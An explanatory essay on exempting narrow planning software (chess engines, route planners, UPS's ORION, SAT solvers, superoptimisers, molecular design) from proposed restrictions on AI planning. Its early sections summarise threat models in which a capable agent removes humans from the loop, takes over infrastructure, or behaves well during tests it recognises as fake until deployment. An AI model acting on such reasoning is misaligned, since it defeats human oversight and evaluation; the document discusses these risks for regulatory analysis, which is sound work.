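# Exempting narrow-domain planning software from restrictions on AI planning

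## Why a restriction on AI planning would cover ordinary software

In artificial intelligence, planning means searching through possible sequences of actions, or possible designs, for one that scores well on a stated objective. Programs that do this are called planners. They include chess engines and the programs that route delivery vans, schedule factory work, arrange machine instructions (compilers), look for promising drug molecules, or find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions (SAT solvers). Most of these are narrow-domain planners, built for one kind of problem.

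Some AI researchers want governments to forbid or license the building of AI systems that plan, or at least of the most capable ones. They fear that a system able to plan much better and much further ahead than people could use that ability to escape human control. A binding rule of this sort is a restriction on AI planning. If the rule describes planning in abstract terms, it also covers van-routing programs, which its advocates do not mean to restrict, because at that level of description those programs perform the same operation as the systems they fear. A legislature that wants to leave ordinary software alone therefore needs an exemption test, a condition that a planner must meet to fall outside the rule.

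### What a planner computes

A planning problem has four parts:

- a set of states, *S*, where each state is a full description of the modelled situation at one moment;
- a set of actions, *A*, known as the action space, which supplies every step of every plan;
- a transition model, *T*, which gives the state *T*(*s*, *a*) that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*;
- an objective function, *J*, which gives each candidate plan its score.

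A plan is a sequence of actions, π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). Starting from the present state s₀, the program applies the transition model again and again: s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = T(s₁, a₂), and so on up to sₙ. The objective function turns that chain of predicted states into a number. Planning is the search for

π* = argmax J(π),

the plan with the highest score among all those that the action space allows. Where actions have uncertain results, the transition model supplies probabilities in place of a single next state, and the program looks for the highest expected score, the average over outcomes weighted by their probability. This version is very close to the economist's idea of a rational agent, which acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and maximises expected utility. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, start from that idea in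 their own discussion of how to restrict agency, and add that a real system can maximise only approximately and is no less an agent for that.

Planning software normally settles for a good plan because scoring every possible plan would take too long. With ten actions available at every step and plans of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ candidates, and a computer that scored a billion of them each second would need about three thousand years. Practical planners skip most of the candidates, using methods that vary from one kind of software to the next. Searching for a design fits the same scheme, because each action can add a part or the whole design can count as a single action.

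The four parts don't specify a subject or a scale. The formulas are the same whether the states are positions on a chessboard or conditions of a national power grid.

### Why some researchers want to restrict it

Concern about AI planning predates today's AI agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) limited his analysis to systems with advanced capabilities (outperforming the best humans at tasks such as research, hacking or persuasion), agentic planning and strategic awareness. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI listed the ability "to create and act on long-term plans" among the emerging capabilities that concerned it most. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) grouped planning with other such traits under the label "Property X" and suggested capping how much of it any one system may have.

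The best-known proposal for a law comes from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science* whose five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article begins with reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a program learns to choose the actions that bring it a numerical reward. If a very capable agent trained this way aims to maximise its reward, and people can withhold that reward, then plans that leave people with that power score lower than plans that take it away. The agent therefore has an incentive to remove humans from the loop if it gets the chance. The article extends this argument to what it calls long-term planning agents, or LTPAs, in general.

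Michael Cohen listed the conditions the argument depends on in a podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, recorded in September 2024. He said the agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and must gather information whenever the benefit outweighs the downside. It must be unable to rule out in advance that tampering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward. Experimenting with that channel must not have an extremely large downside. The agent must also have actions available that would lead to a successful takeover. The argument does not cover a system that fails any of these conditions, though such a system may have other faults.

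Cohen said in the interview that he would ban such systems rather than rely on testing them because no valid test exists. If testers give an agent a real opportunity to escape control, it may take it. If they give it a fake one, the test works only on agents that cannot tell it is fake, and an agent that can tell has every reason to behave well until deployment. He said researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the trick works on the best agents of the day, and none of them would have any bearing on the first agent that recognised a test. The article concludes, "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on the resources used to produce them.

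### Who counts as a long-term planning agent

Jakub Kraus, the host of the podcast, put the definition of an LTPA to Cohen, who went on to say that a legislature should write it into law. Under this definition, an LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it ranks plan A above plan B when it expects A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The definition's three parts are the design purpose, the ranking by expected success and the long time horizon.

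An earlier design of Cohen's, Boxed Myopic AI, shows why he cares about the horizon. The agent works in separate episodes in a sealed room with one human. When the human presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. Nothing that happens outside the room can add to that episode's score, so the agent has no incentive to plan to affect events there, even if it can predict how its advice will change the world.

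The ban applies only to LTPAs that are "dangerously capable", not to every system that meets the definition. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, quotes the article's criterion that a system falls in this class if its developers train it with "enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities", so the judgement comes before the system exists. In the interview, Cohen said the procedure would be to list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and training regime that would produce them. His example of a measure was the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary arithmetic steps, performed during training. He called it rough and crude and did not commit to a figure, mentioning ten to the "20 something" and then, perhaps,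 the "30 something". He would also exempt systems that purely imitate humans, since he expects even a perfect imitator to be no more competent than the people it imitates.

Osogami objects that the article's only specific criterion is training resources. Recent agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation at the time of use, which a count of training operations leaves out. A language model may, for example, explore a tree of possible steps before it answers. Osogami would instead regulate agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out on their own. His objection seems right to me for planners, because a planner may search extensively without having had any training.

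Cohen acknowledged that his ban would stop some LTPAs that would be "not only benign but magnificent", because nobody yet knows how to tell them from the dangerous ones. He was not optimistic about drawing the line much more closely and thought it too risky for regulators to wait until someone did. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, quotes the proposal and takes it seriously, but advises "great caution" in building agents rather than a ban.

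### A draft treaty that restricts training

A second proposal goes further than Cohen's in most respects and yet hardly touches planning. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone may spend on training an AI:

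| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Further training of a model that predates the agreement has a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP. The team estimates that a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The thresholds are provisional. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numbers as guesses.

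The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, these limits apply to work that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and the text explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. A separate clause lets the coalition's technical body grant exemptions from the training limits for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP, under oversight.

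The draft agreement's duties apply to training runs, chips and research, not to planning as such. Its definition of AI covers any computer system whose tasks require thought, planning or learning, or action in the physical world, in society or on networks. A route planner is arguably AI under that wording, but the classification has very little effect, because a planner that a programmer wrote by hand has no training run to report. At most, the hardware rules would affect its owner. The draft places every large cluster of AI chips in a monitored facility and gives "every supercomputer" as an example, so a molecular design search on such a machine would be lawful but run under inspection.

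Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and say that it should not apply to obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. But they are reluctant to narrow it, because a treaty that banned only machine learning might encourage researchers to rapidly develop some other kind of AI outside the definition.

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) explains that a legal definition is over-inclusive if it includes cases that need no regulation given the rule's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be regulated. He ties over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality in EU law, under which Union action may not go beyond what its objectives require, and under-inclusion to the requirement that a rule be effective. His example of over-inclusion is game-playing software, which existing definitions of AI cover although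 it clearly needs no regulation. The carve-outs in the MIRI draft address over-inclusion, but the clause that creates them leaves the decision to an official's judgement of what is safe, so a developer cannot tell from that clause whether a program qualifies.

### A route planner, clause by clause

Suppose a legislature regulates planning itself and needs wording to cover "AI systems that search for high-scoring plans". The closest wording in the research literature is a definition of an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like for elements that "score high according to some objective function" that is "explicitly represented within the ...". Hubinger and colleagues wrote this definition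 for research, not for a statute. They were concerned that training might produce a neural network that runs its own search, towards an objective its developers did not choose.

A small route planner has to find the fastest way for a van to get from the depot to a customer. The van can go over the bridge (4 minutes, then 9), past the station (6 minutes, then 5), or around the ring road (14 minutes). The states are the junctions, and the actions are the roads that leave each junction. The transition model is the map, which shows where each road ends. The objective function adds up the minutes and negates the total, so faster routes score higher. The three routes score −13, −11 and −14, so the program returns the one past the station.

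| Clause of the definition | The route planner |
|---|---|
| A system | A program on a phone or an office server |
| Internally searching | It compares the routes in memory and displays only the winner |
| A search space of possible plans | Every sequence of roads from depot to customer |
| Elements that score high | −11 beats −13 and −14 |
| An explicitly represented objective function | A few lines of code that add up minutes |

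A route planner meets every criterion in the table, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that planning algorithms are optimizers. The last row, on the objective function, is harder to apply to a large neural network. Anyone who opens a route planner's source code can point to the objective function, but nobody may be able to tell whether a large neural network has one. Hubinger and colleagues treat the question of when training produces an optimizer as a matter for research. A restriction worded this way would therefore apply most clearly to software that worries no one. It might not cover more worrying systems, whose developers could argue for years about whether it applied.

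Cohen's definition does better, because the route planner meets only its first two parts. The program is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it ranks them by how well it expects them to serve a goal. It does not meet the third part, a long time horizon, because the trip takes eleven minutes and the program gives no weight to anything after arrival. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook account of planners, uses almost the same case to illustrate an "indefinite horizon." An agent on its way to a location may not know how many steps the journey will take, but its planning stops at the destination.

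Restricting only long-horizon planning would still cover some harmless planners. A program that schedules how a mine is dug over thirty years has a long horizon by any ordinary reading. It is also unclear whether lawyers should measure the horizon in years or in steps. A compiler can order thousands of instructions for a program that finishes in a millisecond, so its horizon could be long by one measure and short by the other.

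In those cases, the capability condition has to exclude the software from the restriction, and it does if capability is judged by what the software can do. Neither the mine scheduler nor the route planner meets the conditions Cohen set out for his argument. Neither forms hypotheses about the world beyond the data it receives, and neither can take an action that reaches the code that computes its score, let alone one that leads to a takeover. Measuring capability by training resources would also exclude them, because a hand-written planner uses none. But that measure would exclude a dangerous hand-written planner too, if one existed, which is Osogami's objection again.

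The capability condition is still difficult to apply in practice, because someone has to judge what a given planner could do. Schuett says people should be able to apply a legal definition with little effort, using information they typically have. An exemption test would instead rely on a feature of the software that an inspector can check. The way planners are built suggests three candidates. The first is a closed action space, which the developer fixes in advance so that no action can add new actions or change what the existing ones do. The second is operation only inside a simulator, a program that models an environment and computes what each action would lead to. The third is the absence of real-world actuators, which means that the planner has no channel, such as a motor, a payment or a network command, through which its output changes the world without a further human decision.

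## How six kinds of everyday software search for plans

Each of those three tests depends on a fact about the planner: which actions it can put into a plan, what predicts their results, or who receives the output. The objective function is also worth recording because it determines what the search is for. All four facts differ a good deal between, say, a chess engine and a program that looks for drug molecules, and for some kinds of software they are not what a legislator would guess.

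### Chess engines

A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. Unlike planning a drive, planning in chess has to account for an opponent, who chooses every second action. The standard method, minimax, scores each move on the assumption that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. The program looks ahead a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and scores each position it reaches at that depth, high if White stands well and low if Black does. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions one ply later if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is to move.

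Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +3 and +5. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth −1, so the program can abandon B without examining the second reply. Black can hold White to −1 or less after B, and White can already get +3 from A. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning (alpha and beta are the scores that White and Black can already be sure of). It never changes the value that minimax would find.

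A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six plies ahead means searching 35⁶ lines, or about 1.8 billion. If the program tried the best move first in every position, alpha-beta would need to search only about 86,000 lines, which is twice the square root of the full number. No engine can order its moves that well, since it would have to know the best moves in advance, but trying captures and moves that refuted similar lines first achieves some of this saving. Engines also tend to search the moves late in their list less deeply, which is riskier than alpha-beta because it can miss a good move.

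Stockfish, a free engine that regularly wins the computer chess championships, searches over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the Stockfish 18 release notes reprinted in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026). At that speed, it would take nearly four seconds to search the full six-ply tree and less than a thousandth of a second to search the perfectly pruned one.

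Until 2020, Stockfish scored the final positions with a handwritten formula that gave credit for things like extra pieces and a safe king. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a reference page on the network, it had four layers and roughly halved the engine's search speed. The engine still gained at least 80 Elo rating points, enough to score about 61% against the older version. The Stockfish team dropped the handwritten formula altogether in version 16.1. For version 19, released in 2026, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, using scores from the network of another engine, Leela.

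A modern chess engine uses machine learning mainly in its objective function, while people wrote the search. The objective function is explicit only in a limited sense, because anyone can find the file that holds the network but can't read the network as a formula.

Stockfish's model of the game is exact because the rules of chess determine the position that follows from any move. Stockfish reads a position and prints a move, both as text, and the interface that launched it shows the move to a person or plays it in an online game.

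### Route planners

The van from the earlier example can reach its customer over the bridge, past the station or around the ring road. Suppose the map also has a one-minute side street from the bridge to the station and a three-minute dead end from the depot to a quarry. The standard method for finding the fastest route is Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959. It keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, with the shortest time found so far to each. At every step it picks the junction with the shortest time that it has not yet dealt with, and checks whether the roads from there give a faster way to any other junction.

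| Junction | Minutes from depot | Times that change |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | Quarry 3, bridge 4, station 6, customer 14 |
| Quarry | 3 | None |
| Bridge | 4 | Station falls to 5, customer to 13 |
| Station | 5 | Customer falls to 10 |
| Customer | 10 | Search ends |

The fastest route now goes over the bridge, down the side street and past the station. The program can stop as soon as it takes the customer off the list, because every junction still on the list is at least ten minutes away and no road takes negative time.

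Dijkstra's algorithm wasted a step on the quarry, and on a real map it would waste many more, because it works outwards in all directions until it has dealt with every junction nearer than the destination. The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") reduces the waste by adding to each junction's time an estimate of the time still to go. Suppose the estimate is nine minutes from the quarry, five from the bridge and four from the station. The quarry's total is 3 + 9 = 12, while the customer's is 10, so the search ends without dealing with the quarry. The answer is still exact as long as the estimate never drops along a road by more than the minutes the road takes.

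An obvious estimate of travel time is the straight-line distance divided by the highest speed on the map. Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015) report in the survey *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* that this gives little or no gain on real roads. The program can make better estimates by calculating in advance the distances from a small set of landmarks to every junction.

Contraction hierarchies take this idea of preparation much further. As Geisberger, Sanders and colleagues, in *Exact Routing in Large Road Networks using Contraction Hierarchies*, describe the method, the program removes junctions from the map one at a time, the least important first. Whenever a removal would break a fastest path between the junctions that remain, it adds a shortcut of the same length. On the van's map the steps are these:

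1. The quarry goes first and needs no shortcut, since no route passes through it.
2. Removing the bridge breaks the five-minute path from depot to station. The direct road takes six, so the program adds a five-minute shortcut. The 13-minute path from the depot over the bridge to the customer needs none, because going past the station is faster anyway.
3. Removing the station breaks the ten-minute path from depot to customer. The ring road takes 14, so the program adds a ten-minute shortcut.

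For that trip, the program now finds the last shortcut in a single step and unpacks it into the bridge, the side street and the station. On a large map, one search runs forwards from the start and another backwards from the destination, and both move only towards more important junctions until they meet. Geisberger and colleagues found that a query on a continental road network visits only a few hundred junctions. The order in which junctions are removed affects the speed but not the answer. Finding the best order is intractable, so the program uses rules of thumb, such as preferring to remove a junction when this adds few shortcuts relative to the number of roads it takes away.

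Bast and colleagues report that methods of this kind let computers find driving directions across a continent in milliseconds or less, and that mainstream services use several of them for millions of people a day. All the leading algorithms for roads return answers that are exact only with respect to the map. The map, with a travel time for each road, is the planner's model, so if it doesn't show that a bridge is closed, the route may cross it. The output goes to a driver's screen or to another program, such as the one that steers a self-driving vehicle.

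### Delivery rounds and factory schedules

Choosing the order of a day's deliveries is much harder than finding the fastest road between two of them. A driver with 140 stops can make them in about 10²⁴¹ different orders. Planners of this kind commonly start from a general form, the integer programme:

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, with x integer.

Here x is a list of decisions, each a whole number, and c gives the cost of each. Each row of A and its entry in b set one limit, such as the capacity of a van. Factory schedules have the same form. One entry of x might be 1 if a certain job starts on the lathe at ten o'clock and 0 otherwise. A would then have a row for each machine and hour to prevent two jobs from overlapping.

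A depot must send out 23 pallets. A large van costs €100 and carries ten pallets, and a small one costs €45 and carries four. The costs are c = (100, 45), and the capacity constraint is −10x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ −23, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of large and small vans and the signs are reversed to fit the "at most" form. Branch and bound, the classic exact method, first solves the problem with fractions of a van allowed, because that version is easy to solve. If the answer contains a fraction, the solver splits the problem in two around that value and repeats.

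| Condition added | Cheapest answer, fractions allowed | Cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 large | €230 | Split on large vans |
| At least 3 large | 3 large | €300 | Keep as best plan so far |
| At most 2 large | 2 large, 0.75 small | €233.75 | Split on small vans |
| At most 2 large, no small | None, as 20 pallets is the limit | | Discard |
| At most 2 large, at least 1 small | 1.9 large, 1 small | €235 | Split on large vans |
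| Exactly 2 large, at least 1 small | 2 large, 1 small | €245 | New best plan |
| At most 1 large, at least 1 small | 1 large, 3.25 small | €246.25 | Discard |

The last row matters most. Allowing fractions can only make a plan cheaper, so if the cheapest fractional plan with at most one large van costs €246.25, every real plan with at most one large van costs more than €245, and the solver can reject them all without listing them. By the same reasoning, the first row guarantees that no plan costs less than €230, so someone in a hurry could stop at any later point and know how far the best plan so far might be from the optimum.

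For some real problems even this is too slow. UPS uses a system called ORION to order the stops of its American drivers, who each serve about 140 to 160 customers a day. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) formulates the problem as an integer programme but reports that solving it would take too long. Drivers leave as soon as their vans are full, and one idle minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year.

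ORION therefore uses local search. The program starts with a complete order of stops and changes part of it, for instance by cutting a few links between stops and joining the pieces differently. It normally keeps the change if the cost falls. ORION also uses simulated annealing, which sometimes keeps a change for the worse so that the search does not get stuck at an order that no small change improves. Local search finds good routes quickly but does not prove that they are the best. UPS treats the details of ORION as a trade secret.

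ORION's objective function adds up the driver's time and mileage, time spent waiting, a penalty for lateness, and a penalty for serving a customer much earlier or later in the round than usual. The first version left out the last penalty, and UPS halted the tests because drivers could not use the routes. The order of stops changed from day to day and ignored how workers had loaded the van, and some business deliveries came near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages. UPS also found that it had few written rules about what made a route good, so the team had to work out by hand what the company wanted before writing it as a formula. The team later changed the formula to penalize left turns and zigzagging across busy streets more heavily.

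During the roughly four hours of morning loading, ORION recalculates every van's route once a minute, and it can calculate 30,000 routes a minute. Dispatch planners see the expected workload and adjust it between vans, and drivers can view their routes on a map before they leave. In an interview in Esri's *Data and AI*, Jack Levis of UPS said that the order of deliveries never changed once a driver had left the building, though the company was working on updates during the day. In June 2026 UPS described a network that would use AI in "planning, routing and execution" and adapt to changing conditions, but it did not mention ORION.

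UPS put the cost of building and deploying ORION at $295 million and its cumulative savings by December 2015 at $320 million. It projected savings of $300 million to $400 million a year, and 100 million fewer miles, once all 55,000 drivers had the system. *UPS’ ORION software doesn’t defy the law of physics*, an article in the trade publication FreightWaves, later gave an average saving of 6 to 8 miles per route per day. That is consistent with the projection, since seven miles a day for 55,000 drivers over 250 days comes to about 96 million miles. But all these figures come from UPS. Holland and colleagues wrote their paper for a prize competition, and the group that verified the savings, although independent of the project, reports to the company's chief financial officer. Holland and colleagues do acknowledge weaknesses, including that some drivers can still do better than ORION.

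### SAT solvers

Each condition that a SAT solver (the name is short for "satisfiability") has to meet is a clause, a set of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Here are six clauses over seven true-or-false variables, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

1. a ∨ e
2. ¬a ∨ b
3. ¬c ∨ d
4. ¬e ∨ f
5. ¬b ∨ ¬e ∨ g
6. ¬f ∨ ¬g

The second clause means "if a, then b". Seven variables allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, few enough to try one by one. But each additional variable doubles the number, and 300 variables allow more than 10⁹⁰.

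Modern solvers rely on conflict-driven clause learning, which *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) describes as storing the causes of failed attempts. *LangSAT* (2025) describes the method as a loop of four routines: working out forced values, choosing a variable to guess, analysing conflicts and backtracking. A solver might work through the six clauses as follows.

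The solver guesses that a is true. Clause 2 then forces b to be true, a step called unit propagation. Nothing more follows, so it guesses that c is true, and clause 3 forces d. Next it guesses that e is true. Clause 4 forces f, and clause 5 forces g because b and e are both true. But clause 6 forbids f and g together, so the solver reaches a conflict.

The solver traces the conflict back to its causes, whereas a simpler program would undo the last guess and carry on. The value of f came from e, and the value of g came from b and e, so b and e can never both be true. The solver records this as a new clause, ¬b ∨ ¬e, which rules out 32 of the 128 combinations at once.

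The solver then returns to the point just after the first guess and cancels its guess about c, which had nothing to do with the failure. Under the rule given in *Backjumping is Exception Handling* (2020), the solver goes back to a level where the new clause has only one alternative left, so that the clause forces a value almost immediately. Here b is already true, so e must be false. The solver guesses c again, then guesses f, which forces g to be false, and all six clauses hold. If a conflict had come up with no guess in force, the solver would have proved that no solution exists.

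The stored clauses accumulate, and as the subtitle of *Too much information* (2022) has it, solvers "need to forget learned clauses" as well.

A SAT solver fits the definition of a planner a little awkwardly. Its objective function has only two values, one if every clause holds and zero if any fails, and a lawyer could argue that a yes-or-no condition is not a score. That argument would not help a developer much, because programmers can add a numerical score to minimize. *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs* (2014) builds on the same kind of solver to find the solution with the lowest score rather than just any solution.

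The solver also has no model of any particular subject. Any information in the clauses about circuits, timetables or the effects of a robot's actions comes from the person or program that wrote the encoding, which translates the original problem into clauses. The solver usually returns its answer to a program, too. Many solvers let another program add and remove clauses and then run the solver again, and they keep what they have learned where it still applies.

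### Compilers

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor runs. It does most of this work in a series of passes, each of which applies fixed rules to the code. A peephole optimiser, for example, looks for short instruction patterns listed in a table and replaces each with a faster sequence. Other passes remove repeated calculations, or move a calculation out of a loop if its result never changes. These passes improve one version of the program step by step, rather than generating several complete versions and comparing their scores.

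Dividing the work like this can lead to worse code, because the best choice in one pass can depend on choices in another, and the choices made in the first pass are fixed before the later ones run. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, point out that the fastest code may be reachable only by considering such choices together. A superoptimiser does this by searching among whole instruction sequences, and is a planner in the full sense.

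Massalin, in *Superoptimizer* (1987), described the first program of that name. It generates every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one of them computes the same function as the original. The best-known result is a program for the sign of a number, which should return −1, 0 or 1. An ordinary compiler produced nine instructions for it, and a clever programmer could manage with six. The search found four. They use two storage locations in the processor and its carry flag, a single bit left over from the last calculation:

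| Instruction | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the input, which moves its sign into the carry flag | Carry 1 | Carry 0 | Carry 0 |
| Set the result to minus the carry | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negate the doubled input, which sets the carry to 1 unless the input was 0 | Carry 1 | Carry 0 | Carry 1 |
| Double the result and add the carry | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The program found for the sign function contains no "if", which is why people tend not to think of it. Most of Massalin's effort went into rejecting wrong candidates quickly. A full logical comparison of two programs allowed only 40 tests a second and limited the search to programs of three instructions. Massalin then had the machine run each candidate on a few chosen inputs, beginning with −1000, 0 and 456 for the sign function, and compare the results. This raised the rate to 50,000 tests a second and the limit to about 12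 instructions, though searches of that length took several hours. Massalin checked the surviving programs by hand.

Trying every sequence becomes hopeless for longer programs, so Schkufza and colleagues gave up completeness. Their system, STOKE, starts from an existing program and makes random changes to it. The cost c of a candidate is the sum of two terms, one for wrong results and one for slowness. If a change brings the cost to c′, STOKE accepts it with probability

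min(1, e^(−β(c′ − c))),

where β is a constant. Any improvement goes through, and a change for the worse goes through less often the worse it is, much as in simulated annealing. Like Massalin's program, STOKE runs its candidates on test inputs, and it counts how many bits of the output are wrong, so that an almost correct program gets credit. The most promising candidates then go to a validator that tries to prove them equivalent to the original.

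STOKE searched for faster code for a routine that multiplies large numbers in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The version it found ran 1.6 times as fast as the GCC compiler's output at its highest general setting, and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. STOKE can handle only code without loops, so it could not replace a compiler.

Massalin also suggested running the search in advance and putting its discoveries into a peephole optimiser's table. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, brought the technique to GCC. With such a table, the search runs once on an engineer's machine and the compiler only looks up the results, so an inspector who examined the compiler alone would find no superoptimiser in it.

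A superoptimiser is also the only one of the six kinds that routinely carries out its candidate plans while still comparing them. It determines what an instruction does largely by running it on the processor, rather than by consulting a separate model.

### Molecular design

Chemists use planners for two different jobs: deciding which molecule to make, and deciding how to make it.

Software for choosing molecules usually works by repeatedly generating, scoring and selecting candidates. A program might hold a pool of 100 molecules and make ten variants of each, either by swapping atoms or fragments or by sampling from a neural network trained to generate plausible molecules. It scores the thousand variants, keeps the best hundred and starts again. The score is typically a weighted sum that gives credit for how strongly the molecule should bind to its target in the body and deducts for predicted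 toxicity or for being hard to make. Reversing the sign of the toxicity term makes the same loop search for poisons. Other programs, often neural networks trained on laboratory measurements, supply the predictions used in the score. A search that runs long enough will tend to find molecules that score well only because those predictions are wrong.

Working out how to make a molecule is closer to planning in the everyday sense. Chemists work backwards from the molecule they want, a method called retrosynthesis. To make aspirin, a chemist looks for a reaction that produces it and finds that salicylic acid and acetic anhydride react to form it. A laboratory can buy both, so the plan is complete. If it could not buy salicylic acid, the chemist would look for a reaction that produces that too. The state is the set of molecules that still need a source, and each action applies a known type of reaction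 in reverse.

The difficulty is the number of reactions. Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, extracted 301,671 reaction rules from a database of 12.4 million published reactions, and on average about 46,000 of them matched a given molecule. A six-step plan would have some 10²⁸ candidates, against 1.8 billion for six plies of chess. Chess engines can also score a half-finished line, whereas chemists often disagree about how easy an intermediate molecule is to make. The team therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing it out to the end. It repeats four phases:

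1. **Selection.** Starting from the target molecule, the program follows the most promising branch of the tree so far, with some preference for branches it has hardly explored.
2. **Expansion.** At the end of the branch, a neural network ranks the reactions that could have produced the molecule and passes on at most 50. A second network discards those that probably would not work.
3. **Rollout.** From one of the new positions, the program quickly picks further reactions, with a third and faster network supplying the odds, until everything left is available to buy or it reaches a depth limit.
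4. **Update.** Success earns a reward of 1, partial success a smaller reward and failure −1. The program adjusts the values of the positions along the branch accordingly.

*Towards "AlphaChem"* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, described retrosynthesis as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for planning when actions may have uncertain results. The limit of 50 reactions per step reduces the six-step count from 10²⁸ to about 16 billion, and the search visits only a small part of those. The limit sometimes excludes the reaction that chemists had actually used, which was among the network's first 50 choices only 72.5% of the time, although there is almost always more than one way to make a molecule.

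Segler and colleagues tested the system on 497 molecules first reported after 2014, with its networks trained only on earlier reactions. Given a minute per molecule, it found a route for 92% of them. An older search method solved 71% with the same ranking network and 4% with a handwritten scoring rule. Chemists could not tell the system's routes from those in the published literature.

"Solved" here means that the program found a route on paper back to known starting materials. Nobody ran all of those reactions. The network that screens out unworkable reactions is the weakest part of the model because databases seldom record failures, so the team had to invent 100 million failed reactions to train it. The network also does not account for conditions such as temperature or solvent. A chemist who receives the plan will normally notice a bad step or discover it in the laboratory. But Segler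 and colleagues also looked forward to robots that would carry out the syntheses automatically, in which case a machine would receive the plan instead of a chemist.

### The four facts for each kind

The table lists the two jobs in molecular design separately because they have little in common except their recipient. For compilers, it covers only the part that searches.

| Planner | Action space | Objective function | Model that predicts results | Who or what receives the output |
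|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Legal moves for both sides | Score of the final position, from a neural network in Stockfish | Rules of chess, with the opponent's best reply | Chess interface, then a player or an online game |
| Route planner | Roads leaving each junction | Total travel time or a similar cost | Map with a time for each road | Driver, or another program |
| Logistics or scheduling optimiser | Whole-number decisions; in ORION, the order of stops | Total cost; in ORION, driving, waiting, lateness and unfamiliar order | Tables of costs and limits; in ORION, travel times from UPS's map | Dispatch planner and driver, or factory staff |
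| SAT solver | Setting a variable to true or false | Whether every clause holds, sometimes with a cost | None of its own; the encoding supplies it | Usually the program that called it |
| Superoptimiser | Processor instructions | Length in Massalin's program; errors plus slowness in STOKE | Running the candidate on test inputs, then a check by hand or by a validator | Programmer, or a compiler's table |
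| Molecular design, choosing a molecule | Changes to atoms or fragments | Weighted sum of predicted properties | Programs that predict those properties | Chemist |
| Molecular design, planning a synthesis | Known reactions in reverse | Reward for reaching materials that are available | Reaction rules and a network that screens out unlikely ones | Chemist, or potentially a laboratory robot |

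## Testing for a closed action space

A planner has a closed action space if it can only combine actions from a list fixed in advance. The case for exempting such planners starts from Cohen's condition that a dangerous agent must have actions available that would lead to a takeover. People can read the list and look for such actions before the planner runs.

A closed list may still contain dangerous actions. A program that plans when to open a dam's gates may have only two actions for each gate, but a bad plan could flood a town. With a closed list, an inspector knows which actions to consider but still has to decide whether they are acceptable.

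### Three readings of "closed"

A legislature could use the word "closed" to impose any of three requirements, and an inspector would check each one in a different place.

| Reading | Requirement | What an inspector examines |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The planner uses only actions that the developer listed in advance | The code that generates candidate actions |
| Fixed meanings | Each action on the list always has the same effect in the world | The person or program that receives the output, and what happens next |
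| No growth | No action gives the planner further actions | Any action that could change the planner's code, data, equipment or connections |

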